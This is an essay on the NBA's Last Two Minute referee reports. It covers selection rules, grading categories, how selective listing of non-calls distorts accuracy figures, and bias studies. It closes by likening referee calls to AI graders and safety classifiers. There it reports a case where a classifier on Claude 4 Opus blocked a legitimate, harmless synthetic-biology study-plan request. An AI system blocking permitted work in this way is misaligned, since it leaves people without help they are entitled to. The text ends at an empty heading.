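# Publishing reviews of disputed decisions: the NBA's Last Two Minute reports and the grading and safety decisions of AI developers

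## What the NBA publishes after a close game

The National Basketball Association (NBA), North America's top professional basketball league, grades its own referees' decisions in Last Two Minute reports. Since March 2015, it has published one the day after every game that was close near the end. Reviewers watch the last two minutes on video and mark every whistle right or wrong, as well as some of the moments when the referees could have blown a whistle but did not. Fans and sportswriters mostly call the reports L2Ms.

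An NBA game lasts 48 minutes, in four quarters of 12, with five-minute overtime periods if the scores are level. Three referees stop play for fouls and violations. A foul is mostly illegal contact with an opponent, and it can earn the other side free throws, which are unguarded shots worth one point each. A violation, such as stepping out of bounds, usually gives the other team the ball. Players bump into each other all the time and most of the contact is legal, so referees often have to make discretionary calls, in which they apply a rule that leaves room for judgement, at full speed and from a single angle. A whistle is a call, and a decision to let play continue when the referees could have blown the whistle is a non-call. Spectators can see a wrong call and argue about it, but a missed foul leaves no entry in the play-by-play record, as Guan and Zhou (2026) point out in *Missed Fouls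 under Selective Review*, a statistical study of the reports.

### Press releases, then reports

Before 2015, the NBA discussed refereeing mistakes only occasionally. If a wrong decision late in a game had caused enough of a stir, the league issued a statement admitting the error. KSL (2016), a broadcaster in Salt Lake City, recalled that fans and teams could not tell which plays would get a statement. ESPN's *Refs' 'last 2 minutes' of calls in play* (2015) covered the launch of the Last Two Minute reports and quoted Mike Bantom, who ran referee operations at the time. He said the old practice was unfair to referees because the plays the league discussed "always tended to be errors".

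League staff were already grading all 48 minutes and giving each team the record of its own calls, KSL explained, but none of this was public. In March 2015 the league began publishing a small part of this work on a fixed schedule, including decisions that were correct.

The league explains why it publishes the reports in a list of frequently asked questions, which atlhawksfanatic, the pseudonymous keeper of a public dataset of the reports, has quoted at length. The league wants to build "a greater awareness and understanding of the rules", and it calls the reports "a mechanism of accountability to our fans and the media". It also thought it fair to show the decisions that referees get right, which it put at roughly 90 percent, though that figure depends heavily on which non-calls are counted. Bantom hoped that fans would appreciate how hard the job is and "how good they are at it". These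 aims fit together only loosely. In the same report, the league has reason to look hard for missed calls, so that it can answer for mistakes, and to list plenty of correct decisions, so that it can show its referees are good.

Bantom said that the referees welcomed the change. But their union's lawyer said at the launch that the union had taken no part in designing the process, and in 2016 the union asked the league to stop releasing the reports, according to the University of Georgia's *NBA Last 2-Minute reports* (2016).

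### Which games get a report

A rule set in advance determines which games the reviewers cover and which parts of those games they review. Under the original version, a game qualified if the teams were within five points of each other with two minutes left in the fourth quarter, and the reviewers covered those two minutes and all of any overtime. The league published reports on 410 of the 1,230 games in the 2015-16 regular season. Guan and Zhou applied the rule to the play-by-play records and found 406 qualifying games, all of which had reports. In the other four games with reports, the teams were six to ten points apart at the two-minute mark and later came within three. Guan and Zhou attributed those four reports to the league's discretion.

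Since the 2017-18 season, a game qualifies for a report if the lead is three points or fewer at any moment in the last two minutes of the fourth quarter or of overtime. A game with a five-point lead at the two-minute mark no longer gets a report if the lead only grows from there, but a game with a nine-point lead at that mark now does if the lead shrinks to three with ten seconds left. The number of regular-season reports rose from 403 to 452 in the first year of the new rule, by Guan and Zhou's count, although theScore's *NBA limits L2M Reports to games within 3 points* presented the rule as a tightening. There were 391 reports in 2024-25.

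The league separately reduced its overtime coverage. Reviewers last graded a full five-minute overtime in May 2016, according to atlhawksfanatic, who found no public explanation for the change. Since then, reviewers have graded only the final two minutes of each overtime period.

Such a rule prevents the league office from picking games after seeing how the refereeing went, but it also means that a mistake outside the window gets no verdict, however obvious it was. For most of a game, public admissions of mistakes are still as irregular as they were before 2015. In October 2026, LaMelo Ball of the Minnesota Timberwolves travelled (took too many steps without bouncing the ball) on his way to a three-point basket against Miami, and the referees didn't call it. The play was in the second quarter, so no report would cover it. TSN's *Referees admit missed call on Ball’s obvious travel* (2026)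 reported that the referees' own association posted a clip confirming the miss.

### What the reviewers list, and the four grades

According to ESPN, a senior manager from the league's basketball operations or referee staff reviews each play. When the league launched the reports, it set a deadline of 5 p.m. on the day after the game. The reviewers have several camera angles and, unlike the referees when they made the calls, know how the game ended.

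The report includes every call in the window, but it cannot include every non-call because there is no end to them. As atlhawksfanatic observes, each legal dribble could count as a correct decision not to call an illegal one. Even counting only moments when two opponents come within about three feet of each other, Guan and Zhou found some 24,500 in the review windows of 223 games, or around 110 a game. Referees called a foul in fewer than 3 of every 100 of these moments.

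The reviewers apply a materiality rule to decide which non-calls to list. The league's wording in February 2016 was "material plays directly related to the outcome of a possession", and in a memo that month it described these as the "more obvious or noticeable plays", along with controversial ones and those "being talked about". The later list of questions and answers adds plays that have left teams, journalists or fans confused about a rule. The materiality rule requires much more judgment than the scope rule. Anyone with a record of the score can work out which games qualify, but two careful reviewers could watch the same two minutes and list different material non-calls. The league does not publish how many non-calls the reviewers leave out.

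Each play on the list then gets a grade:

| | The decision was right | The decision was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **The referees blew the whistle** | Correct call (CC) | Incorrect call (IC) |
| **The referees let play continue** | Correct non-call (CNC) | Incorrect non-call (INC) |

A call is incorrect if the referees stopped play for something that was not an offence, or for the wrong offence, and a non-call is incorrect if they did not call an offence that occurred. The reviewers mark a decision wrong only on "clear and conclusive" video evidence, so a doubtful case counts as correct. They add a short written comment and a link to the video. Since 2017-18 they have also grouped the plays by possession, so readers can more easily follow one team's attack from start to finish.

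KSL noted in 2016 that the reports did not name the referees. The Pudding (2017), a data-journalism site, manually added the official who made each incorrect call, but it could attribute a missed call only to the whole crew of three.

In the 2015-16 regular season the reviewers listed 6,277 plays, about 15 a game. They graded 2,296 as correct calls, 106 as incorrect calls, 3,086 as correct non-calls and 593 as incorrect non-calls. The other 196 have no grade, but their comments typically include a tag such as "Detectable with stop watch" or "Observable in enhanced video". atlhawksfanatic treats these plays as effectively missed infractions, because something illegal happened and the referees didn't call it, while Guan and Zhou leave them out. The number of errors varies a lot from game to game. The longest list of errors that KSL had found by April 2016 came from a double-overtime game between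 Minnesota and Washington, with 14 wrong decisions, nine in Minnesota's favour.

The reports have also become longer. atlhawksfanatic's *Last two minute report data from the NBA* shows about 13 listed plays per period in 2015-16, 21 in 2018-19, and between 17 and 18 in 2023-24. The growth up to 2019 came from correct non-calls. Reviewers listed more than twice as many of these in 2018-19 as in 2015-16.

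### Game 4 of the 2026 Finals

On 10 June 2026 the New York Knicks came back from 29 points down to beat the San Antonio Spurs 107-106 in the fourth game of the Finals, the best-of-seven series that decides the championship. *OG Anunoby writes his name in Knicks and NBA Finals lore* (Thompson, 2026) describes it as the largest comeback in Finals history. The win put the Knicks 3-1 ahead. The league published its Last Two Minute report the next day and admitted two errors.

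The earlier one came with 1:26.0 left, according to TalkBasket (2026). While New York had the ball, San Antonio's centre, Victor Wembanyama, stood too long in the paint, the marked area in front of the basket where a defender may stay only three seconds unless he is guarding someone. The referees did not call the violation, and the reviewers graded that an incorrect non-call, since New York should have had a free throw.

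With 1:02.9 left and the Spurs behind 105-104, their guard Stephon Castle drove along the baseline, closely guarded by Josh Hart of the Knicks. The referees ruled that Castle had stepped out of bounds, and the Spurs lost the ball. The reviewers graded this an incorrect call, writing that Hart "impedes" Castle, who "is incorrectly called for committing an out-of-bounds violation" (quoted in Sports Illustrated's *NBA Admits Costly Blown Call Against Spurs' Stephon Castle*, 2026). Castle had stayed in bounds and Hart had fouled him, so he should have had two free throws and a chance to put San Antonio ahead. The Knicks did not score straight after the turnover, according to the Star-Telegram's version of the story (2026), so the harm to the Spurs was the loss of those free throws.

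One entry covers both a call for a violation that never happened and a missed foul. Reporters wrote of two errors in the game, but someone who counted decisions instead of entries could find three.

Most Spurs fans wanted a verdict on a later play. San Antonio led again, by one point, when De'Aaron Fox broke clear with about 11 seconds left. He could have held the ball and waited for the Knicks to foul him. Instead he tried a layup, a shot from right beside the basket, and OG Anunoby caught up and blocked it (Sports Illustrated, *Why De'Aaron Fox Attempted Botched Layup on Spurs' Final Possession*, 2026). There was some contact with Fox's arm, but the referees didn't call a foul, which would have meant two free throws and possibly a three-point lead. Anunoby then tipped in the winning basket with 1.2 seconds left.

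The reviewers graded the block a correct non-call. They wrote that Anunoby "dislodges the ball from his control before making incidental arm contact". That verdict depends on the order of two events a fraction of a second apart, and on the word "incidental", a judgement about how much contact matters. Whether Castle's foot was on the line is a question of fact. Both plays get a grade from the same set of four, though only the ruling on the block was fully discretionary.

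As with every report, the result stood, and the Knicks kept their win and their 3-1 lead. The league had also left things unchanged after Game 3. Its head of officiating, Monty McCutchen, acknowledged that Wembanyama should have been called for a foul for shoving Jalen Brunson of the Knicks, but the league did not retroactively charge him with a flagrant foul, the more serious kind that can lead to a suspension. Nobody can tell from the Game 4 report whether the Spurs would have won with Castle at the free-throw line, since both teams would have played the last minute differently.

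### The counterparts in AI

AI developers also make disputed decisions under rules that leave room for judgement, and software makes many of these decisions for them. A grader is a person or a model that scores an AI model's answer, either in training, where the score steers what the model learns, or in a test, where it counts towards the model's result. Marking an answer down is roughly like calling a foul. A safety classifier is a smaller model that checks the requests people send to an AI model, or the answers it gives, and flags those that fall under a safety rule, such as one against helping to build weapons. The developer can then block what it flags. Blocking a harmless case is a false positive, the counterpart of an incorrect call. Letting through a case that should have been blocked is a false negative, the counterpart of an incorrect non-call, and like a missed foul it may go undisputed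 because nobody notices it.

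## Measuring accuracy when only some non-calls are reviewed

The NBA has said that its referees are correct roughly 90 percent of the time. The Last Two Minute reports support that figure, but they also support figures of 93 percent and 78 percent for the same games. The figures differ because reviewers include every whistle in the last two minutes but only the non-calls they consider material. Any measure that counts non-calls therefore depends partly on which ones the reviewers included.

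### Three figures from the same games

Guan and Zhou studied 223 games from October 2015 to January 2016 for which there are both reports and public data on the players' movements. They kept only contact fouls, which left 2,283 graded plays: 591 correct calls (CC), 47 incorrect calls (IC), 170 incorrect non-calls (INC) and 1,475 correct non-calls (CNC). They count contact as a "true foul" if the league graded it as a foul, or would have if it had reviewed it, whether or not the league reads its own rulebook correctly.

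| Measure | Formula | Result | Does it depend on which harmless non-calls the reviewers listed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whistles that were right | CC / (CC + IC) | 591 / 638 = 92.6% | No |
| Listed plays that were right | (CC + CNC) / (CC + IC + INC + CNC) | 2,066 / 2,283 = 90.5% | Yes |
| True fouls that referees whistled | CC / (CC + INC) | 591 / 761 = 77.7% | No, but it depends on whether they listed every missed foul |
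| Listed non-calls that were missed fouls | INC / (INC + CNC) | 170 / 1,645 = 10.3% | Yes |

The first figure shows that when referees called a foul, there was one about 93 times in 100, which matters to a player who has just been called for a foul. The 77.7 percent figure shows how often actual fouls get called, which matters more to a player who has taken a hit and heard no whistle. Referees can do well on one measure and badly on the other. For example, a crew that called only the most blatant fouls would almost never make an incorrect call but would miss many fouls.

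The 90.5 percent figure is harder to interpret. Correct non-calls make up nearly two-thirds of the plays behind it. Without any change in the refereeing, the reviewers could have listed half as many, which would have lowered the figure to 86 percent, or twice as many, which would have raised it to 94 percent. The figure is the share of entries in the reports graded "correct", and readers can infer little else from it. It is still the easiest figure to compute and a common one to publish. The Pudding's *NBA Last Two Minute Report* (2017), which the site updated until June 2018, counted 2,197 wrong decisions among 26,822 reviewed plays, an error rate of 8.2 percent.

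Measured accuracy also depends on whether a study counts "take fouls," which the losing team often commits on purpose late in a close game to stop the clock. These fouls are easy to call correctly, so including them makes referees look more accurate. Guan and Zhou removed 381 take-foul entries, 376 of them correct calls. Putting them back would raise the share of whistles that were correct from 92.6 to 95.4 percent, and the share of actual fouls that were whistled from 77.7 to 84.9 percent.

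### Why 77.7 percent is a ceiling

The 77.7 percent would be exact if the reviewers had listed every missed foul in the window. They probably did not, since the materiality rule lets them leave out a missed foul that had no bearing on the possession. Guan and Zhou therefore work with completeness, the share of the missed fouls in the window that the reviewers listed. If completeness is *k*, the 170 listed misses are *k* times the real number, so the real number is 170/*k*. The share of true fouls that the referees whistled is then

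CC / (CC + INC/*k*) = 591 / (591 + 170/*k*).

| Completeness (*k*) | Missed fouls in the 223 games | Missed fouls per game | Share of true fouls whistled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 170 | 0.76 | 77.7% |
| 0.8 | 213 | 0.95 | 73.6% |
| 0.6 | 283 | 1.27 | 67.6% |
| 0.4 | 425 | 1.91 | 58.2% |

Reviewers cannot list more than all of the missed fouls, so *k* is at most 1. If *k* is below 1, dividing 170 by it gives a larger number, which makes the whole fraction smaller. The true share is therefore at most 77.7 percent, however many missed fouls the reviewers left out.

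The argument works only because the reports include every call. If reviewers had also skipped some calls, correct ones might be missing from the 591, and adding them could push the share above 77.7 percent. Guan and Zhou checked this against the play-by-play record, which contains 1,021 fouls in the review windows of these games, excluding technical fouls, which are mostly for misconduct. All 1,021 appear in the reports, 1,017 as calls against the same player, two as entries without a grade and two under another player's name.

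The same problem arises in medical screening when doctors follow up every positive result but only some of the negative ones. They can calculate how often a positive result is right, but they can only put an upper limit on the share of sick patients the test caught.

The 223 games are also only a sample, so the ceiling itself is uncertain. Guan and Zhou repeatedly redrew whole games at random and got a 95 percent interval of 74.4 to 80.6 percent for the ceiling. The true share could still be far below the ceiling.

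The reports don't show how far below that figure the true share of fouls called lies. The number of unlisted missed fouls could be as high as about 24,000, the number of close encounters that drew no whistle. If every one of those had been a foul, the referees would have called 2.4 percent of all fouls, which is implausible but consistent with the counts. Guan and Zhou also tried a less extreme assumption about missed fouls and harmless contacts that looked equally like fouls. They assumed that reviewers were either equally likely to list both kinds or more likely to list the missed fouls by some fixed factor. Depending on that factor, the estimated share of fouls called ranged from 14 to 58 percent. At 14 percent, the referees would have called 2.3 fouls in the closing minutes of each game and missed about 14. To narrow the range, somebody would have to review a sample of the non-calls that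 the reports leave out.

Some indirect evidence suggests that the listing was incomplete. Reviewers listed 0.76 missed fouls per game in the 223 games and 1.26 in the season's other 187 games with reports, most of which came later in the season. The number of correct calls per game showed no trend. The referees may have got worse, or the reviewers may have become stricter or started listing more of what they saw, and the reports don't show which explanation is right. But if the refereeing and the grading standard stayed the same, the earlier reports included at most about 60 percent of the missed fouls, and the ceiling for those games falls to 67.5 percent, the figure for February to April. If only the March reports are used for comparison, the ceiling would be 60.4 percent.

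### What the tracking data add

Guan and Zhou also wanted to know which fouls referees miss. They used tracking data from the 2015-16 season, which is, as far as they know, the only season with public data of this kind. The data record the position of every player and the ball 25 times a second, and they end in late January 2016. From 631 tracked games, Guan and Zhou built a statistical model that estimates how likely referees are to call a foul in an encounter, based mainly on how the players were positioned and moving in the second before. They call this estimate a calling score.

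They then took 540 true fouls from the reports that they could locate in the tracking data. The referees had called 435 of these and missed 105. They had called about 60 percent of the fouls in the lowest-scoring eighth and about 90 percent in the highest-scoring eighth. So referees seem to miss a foul more often when it does not look like a typical one.

Differences between types of foul explain part of this pattern. In a screen, an attacking player stands in a defender's way to free a teammate, which is legal unless the screener moves into the defender. Referees had called 57 percent of the true fouls on screens where the screener was moving off the defender's path, compared with 84 percent of other true fouls. The evidence is less consistent within single types of foul, where the rise is clear for shooting fouls but close to zero for the mixed group of other personal fouls.

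Incomplete listing could also distort this result, but only if it was uneven. If reviewers overlooked the same share of missed fouls at every score, all the percentages would be too high but the rise would remain. To produce the whole rise, the listing would have to be almost four times as complete for fouls with low scores as for those with high scores. A factor of 2.25 would be enough to make the rise statistically uncertain. A gap of that size seems unlikely in that direction, because reviewers favour noticeable plays and high-scoring misses should be easier to notice. This is a reason to believe the pooled result, but the reports contain no data to test this reasoning.

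Guan and Zhou publicly registered the study's main test before running it. The test measured how well the calling score separated the listed missed fouls from the listed correct non-calls. When one play of each kind was picked at random, the missed foul had the higher score 46.9 percent of the time, with an interval of 41.5 to 52.6 percent, which is no better than chance. Selection makes this result misleading. It does not show that the players' positions carry no information about whether there was a foul, although the registered plan had treated the test as evidence on that question.

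After registering the test, they realised that it could not support such a conclusion. Reviewers list harmless contact that looked as though it might be a foul, so the test compared missed fouls with lookalikes and left out the thousands of ordinary brushes between players that nobody would mistake for one. In a simulation where reviewers listed every missed foul and chose the harmless plays by how material they looked, a score with no information came out at 17 percent instead of 50. A model trained on the listed plays would have the same problem, since it would partly learn what draws reviewers' attention.

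### How longer reports raised the accuracy figure

The all-plays figure has also changed over time as the reviewers' choices have changed. atlhawksfanatic, who calls that figure "naive accuracy", calculated that it rose from 87.0 percent in the reports of spring 2015 to 93.2 percent in the 2018-19 season. But the share of "bad calls" also rose over those years, from 24.6 to 43.4 percent. That share is (IC + INC) / (CC + IC + INC), which leaves out correct non-calls.

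| Season | Correct non-calls per period | Listed plays that were right | Wrong decisions as a share of calls plus missed calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014-15 (from March) | 5.1 | 87.0% | 24.6% |
| 2015-16 | 6.5 | 88.5% | 29.1% |
| 2016-17 | 8.4 | 91.4% | 38.8% |
| 2017-18 | 13.1 | 93.8% | 39.1% |
| 2018-19 | 15.1 | 93.2% | 43.4% |

The number of correct non-calls listed tripled, with an abrupt jump in January 2017. Each one adds one to both the top and the bottom of the first fraction, so the percentage rises even if the referees do nothing differently. If the reviewers had listed only 5.1 per period in 2018-19, as they did in 2015, the percentage would have been about 86, slightly below where it started.

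The last column can be misleading, though. atlhawksfanatic's share of bad calls counts plays that reviewers left ungraded as missed calls, but the naive accuracy figures above leave them out. With those plays included, naive accuracy rose only slightly, from 86.5 to 87.4 percent.

Ungraded plays also account for most of the rise in bad calls. If they count as misses, missed calls rose from 1.4 per period in 2015 to 2.5 in 2018-19. Subtracting them, using the two versions of naive accuracy, leaves about 1.3 and 1.2 graded misses per period. Without the ungraded plays, the share of bad calls rose only from about 24 to about 28 percent. Even this smaller rise is due more to fewer whistles than to extra mistakes, because the same number of misses is a larger share of a smaller total.

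The later figures also suggest that reporting practice caused much of the change. In atlhawksfanatic's season table, the share of bad calls dropped from 44 percent in 2018-19 to 25 percent the next year and stayed between 21 and 26 percent until 2023-24. Missed calls fell from 2.55 to 1.08 per period between the same two seasons, and referees are unlikely to have improved that much in one summer. The drop in missed calls is close to the number of ungraded plays per period in 2018-19, about 1.3, so the league most likely stopped listing most of those plays. Correct non-calls stayed at roughly 12 to 15 per period. The share of whistles that were right, which doesn't depend on these reporting choices, was between 95 and 98 percent in every season.

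atlhawksfanatic tested whether the league was deliberately adding correct non-calls to its reports to keep its accuracy near the advertised 90 percent. If reviewers were padding the reports to hide mistakes, reports with mistakes should contain more correct non-calls than the others. In 2018-19, reports with at least one incorrect call averaged 14.99 correct non-calls per period, and those without averaged 15.15. Reports with missed calls averaged 15.08, and those without averaged 15.83. In the first three seasons, reports with a missed call had about one more correct non-call than reports without, but a frantic finish would produce more missed calls and more correct non-calls. atlhawksfanatic concluded that there was little evidence of padding.

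The check can detect reviewers adding correct non-calls to individual reports after finding an error, but not a decision to list more correct non-calls in every report, which would also raise the average. The counts show that reports generally did list more of these non-calls, but they don't show whether anyone intended this to affect the percentage.

### Looking for bias in the reports

Several researchers have used the reports to study whether referees favour some teams or players over others. Comparisons between groups can go wrong in the same way as comparisons between seasons. Suppose that referees miss ten fouls by home players and ten by visitors, and that reviewers list all twenty. If the reviewers also list 90 harmless contacts by home players and 190 by visitors, 10 percent of the listed non-calls on home players will be wrong, compared with 5 percent for visitors. Readers would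 conclude that referees favoured the home team, when the only difference was how many harmless contacts the reviewers listed.

Guan and Zhou put this into a formula. If *u* is the share of true fouls among a group's uncalled contacts, *k* the completeness for that group, and *q* the share of its harmless non-calls that the reviewers list, then

INC / CNC = (*k*/*q*) × *u* / (1 − *u*).

Two groups can be compared on this ratio only if *k*/*q* is the same for both, and the reports do not reveal *k* or *q*. The same problem affects any study that examines which listed non-calls were wrong. Guan and Zhou cite a 2026 study by Tu, which used 42,114 listed non-calls to estimate how often non-calls in each category of play were wrong. Comparing the groups on true fouls, CC / (CC + INC), requires only that completeness be equal in both, and comparing them on whistles alone, CC / (CC + IC), requires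 neither condition.

#### Race

*In-Group Favoritism and Peer Effects in Wrongful Acquittals* (Mocan and Osborne-Christenson, 2022) is the most detailed of the bias studies. Two groups of research assistants watched the linked video clips to identify which referee made each decision, and the economists kept only the plays on which both groups agreed. This left 15,978 decisions by 81 referees in 1,482 games between 2015 and 2019. The regressions compare how black and white referees treated black and white players, after adjusting for the players' positions and statistics, the circumstances of the game and each referee's general strictness.

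The study found no sign that race affected whether referees called a foul, or whether their foul calls were wrong. For missed fouls, however, the estimated favouritism towards players of the referee's own race was 2.2 percentage points, in a sample where 8.5 percent of all non-calls were wrong. Almost all of it came from black referees, whose non-calls were 2.4 points more likely to be wrong when the player who might have committed the foul was black. White referees showed no difference on average.

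Favouritism seemed to depend on the race of the other two referees. Black referees' favouritism disappeared when both were white. White referees favoured white players by about 5 points when both were black, though that estimate rests on only 1,496 decisions. Mocan and Osborne-Christenson suggest that favouritism persists where it does the referee little harm. In their data, a higher rate of incorrect calls reduced a referee's chance of working in the playoffs, the knockout rounds that pay extra, but a higher rate of missed calls did not.

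Selection could distort the comparison between calls and non-calls. The findings on incorrect foul calls use only plays where a referee blew the whistle. The finding on missed fouls uses the share of listed non-calls that were wrong, so its denominator includes thousands of harmless plays that reviewers chose to list. Most of the players in that sample had not committed a foul, so the 2.2 points are not the extra chance of getting away with one.

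Still, if reviewers simply listed more harmless contact by white players than by black players, that would not produce this result. It would affect the figures for black and white referees alike and cancel out when the two are compared. The reviewers would have had to list plays differently according to the race of both the referee and the player. That could happen indirectly, but it requires more assumptions than the explanation in the home-team example. A bigger worry may be the use of video to decide which referee was responsible for a non-call, since any of the three could have blown the whistle.

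#### Home teams, players and teams

Pelechrinis (2023) considered it impossible to know which referee was responsible for a missed foul, so *Quantifying implicit biases in refereeing using NBA referees as a testbed* looks for racial bias in technical fouls, for which the play-by-play record names the referee. Referees gave 0.0204 technical fouls per 48 minutes to players of the other race and 0.0182 to players of their own. The difference is about one technical foul in 450 games, and a third of his simulations with no bias built in produced a larger one. This result is compatible with the finding on missed fouls, because technical fouls are whistles, and Mocan and Osborne-Christenson found no racial bias in whistles either.

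Pelechrinis did use the reports from 2015 to 2022 to study home teams, individual players and whole teams. He left out correct non-calls because their number rose from 6.4 per game in 2015 to almost 14 in 2022, which showed that the reviewers' criteria had changed. For each team, he counted the wrong decisions that helped it (its own fouls that the referees missed and incorrect calls against its opponents) and subtracted those that hurt it. He called the result the net whistle gain.

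Some imbalance will arise by luck. To estimate how much, he calculated how often referees get each type of offence right, incorrectly call it or miss it, and then simulated every decision many times at those rates. According to the reports, referees in the last two minutes of close games called 90 percent of ordinary personal fouls and 79 percent of shooting fouls, but only 40 percent of offensive fouls and 24 percent of travelling violations. They called about 3 percent of defensive three-second violations, the offence by Wembanyama that they missed in Game 4 of the 2026 Finals. By Guan and Zhou's argument, these figures are also upper limits on the true rates.

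Home teams came out about 146 decisions, or 1.6 percent, ahead of what chance would produce. In the playoffs, the advantage was about 7 percent. Nearly all of the overall surplus came from the seasons up to 2019. From 2020 to 2022 it was about nine decisions, well within what chance could produce. Around then, games took place in empty or nearly empty arenas during the pandemic, and coaches gained the right to challenge one call per game. Pelechrinis expected challenges to have little effect because they applied only to whistles, and most mistakes are missed calls. He could not tell whether the drop in home advantage would outlast the pandemic.

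Two earlier studies, as summarised by Guan and Zhou, are consistent with parts of this. Gong found no home advantage in the reports on games played in empty arenas in 2020-21. Deutscher found no home advantage in the first season of reports, and no favouritism towards stars or based on race, though that season had far fewer games.

Pelechrinis tested the 106 players who had been involved in at least 100 calls or missed calls. Twelve had a net whistle gain significantly above expectation. With so many tests, about five would look significant by luck, and he put the chance that all twelve were flukes at about 7 in 1,000. Seven players did significantly worse than expected, but that many could easily be chance, and so could the results for the six teams that stood out in either direction. Pelechrinis thought the pattern among the twelve was too mixed to blame on stardom. They include Dwyane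 Wade, Chris Paul and Jayson Tatum, but also Cody Zeller and Mason Plumlee, and they don't include LeBron James or Stephen Curry.

Because he ignored correct non-calls, the reviewers' choice of harmless plays cannot have created the home advantage, but an uneven search for missed fouls could have. Controversial plays are more likely to be listed, so if visiting teams complained more about missed fouls that hurt them, reviewers might have found more of those. The same concern applies to famous players, whose collisions get more discussion, although that attention would reveal both the fouls they got away with and the fouls against them that referees missed.

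#### Betting lines

In a more recent study, *With the Game on the (Betting) Line*, Belasen, Belasen and Olbrecht (2025) report that referees made 23 percent fewer incorrect calls for visiting underdogs, the teams bookmakers expected to lose, than for their favoured opponents, and 42 percent fewer for home underdogs. The word "for" is ambiguous here, since an incorrect call can help or hurt a team. SIUE (2026), the Illinois university where Ariel Belasen is a professor, describes them as incorrect calls against underdogs, which would mean that more of the errors went against the favourites. The percentage of incorrect calls also differed between games with a narrow betting gap and games with a wide one.

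These are relative differences in rare errors, so the absolute differences are small. If 5 percent of the whistles against one team were wrong, a rate 23 percent lower would be 3.9 percent. The possession-level effects are small as well. According to Edelstein (2025) in *Study*, a summary for the betting trade, the probability that a possession ends in a correct call falls by roughly 0.27 percentage points for every 100 points that the betting line moves towards making the home team an underdog. For visiting teams, it falls by about 0.30 percentage points.

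That measure differs from accuracy. In Edelstein's account, each possession can end in any of the four grades, so fewer correct calls could mean that the referees whistled less, that the players fouled less, or that the reviewers listed more non-calls. Comparing correct with incorrect whistles would avoid the problem of reviewers listing more non-calls. The economists write that the cause could be outside pressure, cognitive bias or something they did not observe. SIUE states that the findings do not suggest referees intentionally favour underdogs or manipulate games.

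## What it means for a reviewed decision to be correct

The accuracy figures and most of the bias studies treat the reviewers' verdict as the truth about each play, although reviewers can be wrong and the rulebook has no clear answer for some plays. Guan and Zhou therefore separate three things: the referees' decision on the floor, the league's verdict after the game, and whether the contact was a foul under the rules. The reports record the first two, but nobody has a record of the third, so the reports directly show only how often the reviewers agreed with the referees.

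The distinction hardly matters for a question of fact, such as whether Stephon Castle stepped out of bounds in Game 4 of the 2026 Finals, but it does matter for the contact on De'Aaron Fox's arm. A reviewer with slow-motion video can see that contact better than the referees did but still has to judge whether it was incidental.

### A standard that favours the original decision

Lawyers use the term "standard of review" for how strong the evidence must be before a reviewer overturns a decision. The NBA's standard is "clear and conclusive" evidence, so reviewers grade whatever the referees did as correct when the video leaves real doubt. Suppose two players collide and the video doesn't settle whether it was a foul. The reviewers would grade a whistle as a correct call and the absence of one as a correct non-call, even though one of those decisions must be wrong if the rules determine an answer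 at all.

There is a good argument for such a standard. Without it, reviewers would overturn decisions whenever they leaned slightly the other way, and many verdicts would only replace one person's judgement with another's. The cost is that the published figures probably flatter the referees. Each kind of mistake by the reviewers moves the figures in a particular direction:

| The reviewers' mistake | Published share of whistles that were right | Published share of true fouls that referees whistled |
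|---|---|---|
| They grade a wrong whistle as correct | Too high | Too high |
| They grade a missed foul as a correct non-call | No effect | Too high |
| They grade a good whistle as incorrect | Too low | Too low |
| They grade harmless contact as a missed foul | No effect | Too low |

Requiring strong evidence makes reviewers more likely to pass a wrong whistle or a missed foul, and less likely to condemn a good decision.

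Guan and Zhou tested how much wrongly approved whistles could matter by supposing that the true number of wrong whistles in their 223 games was up to twice the 47 that reviewers found. Doubling the number would cut the share of whistles that were right from 92.6 to 85.3 percent. The share of true fouls that referees whistled would fall only from 77.7 to 76.2 percent, because the 47 additional wrong whistles would be subtracted from both the whistled fouls and the total. The reports contain nothing that could confirm the assumption.

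Missed fouls on unclear video could matter more, and Guan and Zhou could not put a limit on them. If 5 percent of the 1,475 listed correct non-calls were really fouls, the referees would have whistled 70.8 percent of true fouls. If a tenth of the 170 listed missed fouls were harmless contact, that share would rise to 79.4 percent. The ceiling of 77.7 percent therefore applies to fouls as the league grades them, and the true share under the rulebook could be higher.

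### Plays with no grade

The reviewers leave some plays ungraded, usually because only a stopwatch or enhanced video could have revealed the infraction. Counting these plays as missed calls, as atlhawksfanatic does, has the largest effect in the 2016-17 season, where it lowers the share of all listed plays that were officiated correctly from 91.4 to 82.8 percent.

How ungraded plays are counted matters less for contact fouls. In Guan and Zhou's 223 games, only 34 contact-foul plays have no grade. The referees would have whistled 74.3 percent of true fouls if all 34 were missed fouls, and 78.6 percent if all 34 were correct calls.

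atlhawksfanatic also found a third tag on ungraded plays, "Incidental or immaterial", which has little to do with stopwatches or video. A referee may have seen such an infraction perfectly well and decided that it was too slight to punish. The blank grade therefore covers both infractions that referees could not detect and infractions that they had good reason to ignore.

### Right, and reasonable on what could be seen

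A travel by Caris LeVert of the Brooklyn Nets shows why the league might hesitate to call it a mistake when referees miss an infraction they could not detect. LeVert beat Denver 112-110 with a basket that left 0.3 seconds on the clock. According to DNVR's *NBA says Caris LeVert traveled before game winning shot*, the reviewers found that he had lifted his pivot foot, which a player must keep in place until he starts to dribble, but that this was visible only in enhanced video.

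The non-call was wrong, because LeVert had travelled and the winning basket should not have counted. It was still reasonable given what the referees could see, if the reviewers were right that nobody could have spotted the travel without enhanced video. Denver's fans mainly care about whether the non-call was right, but whether it was reasonable is more useful to someone deciding which referees should work the playoffs, since there is no point in marking referees down for missing something they could not have seen.

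The same two questions apply to a blocked AI request. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) describe a test request for a study plan in synthetic biology, which the safety classifier on Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus blocked. The researchers judged the request to be legitimate and educational, with no weapons risk, so on their reading the block was wrong. The block also seems unreasonable given the information the classifier had, because the harmless purpose was plain from the request itself. The case involved no additional evidence comparable to the enhanced video in the NBA's reviews.

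The answers can differ for other requests. Suppose a vaccine researcher asks how to grow a dangerous virus, and the classifier has only the text of the question. If the developer's rule allows such help for legitimate researchers, the block is wrong, but reasonable given what the classifier had. If the rule forbids giving the information no matter who asks, the block is correct, and the researcher's complaint is about the rule.

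A report could use separate columns for whether a decision was correct and whether it was reasonable. A decision that was wrong but reasonable calls for better information, which could come from video replay during the game or a way for researchers to prove who they are. Retraining the referee or the classifier would do little good.

### Three AI graders and one set of rules

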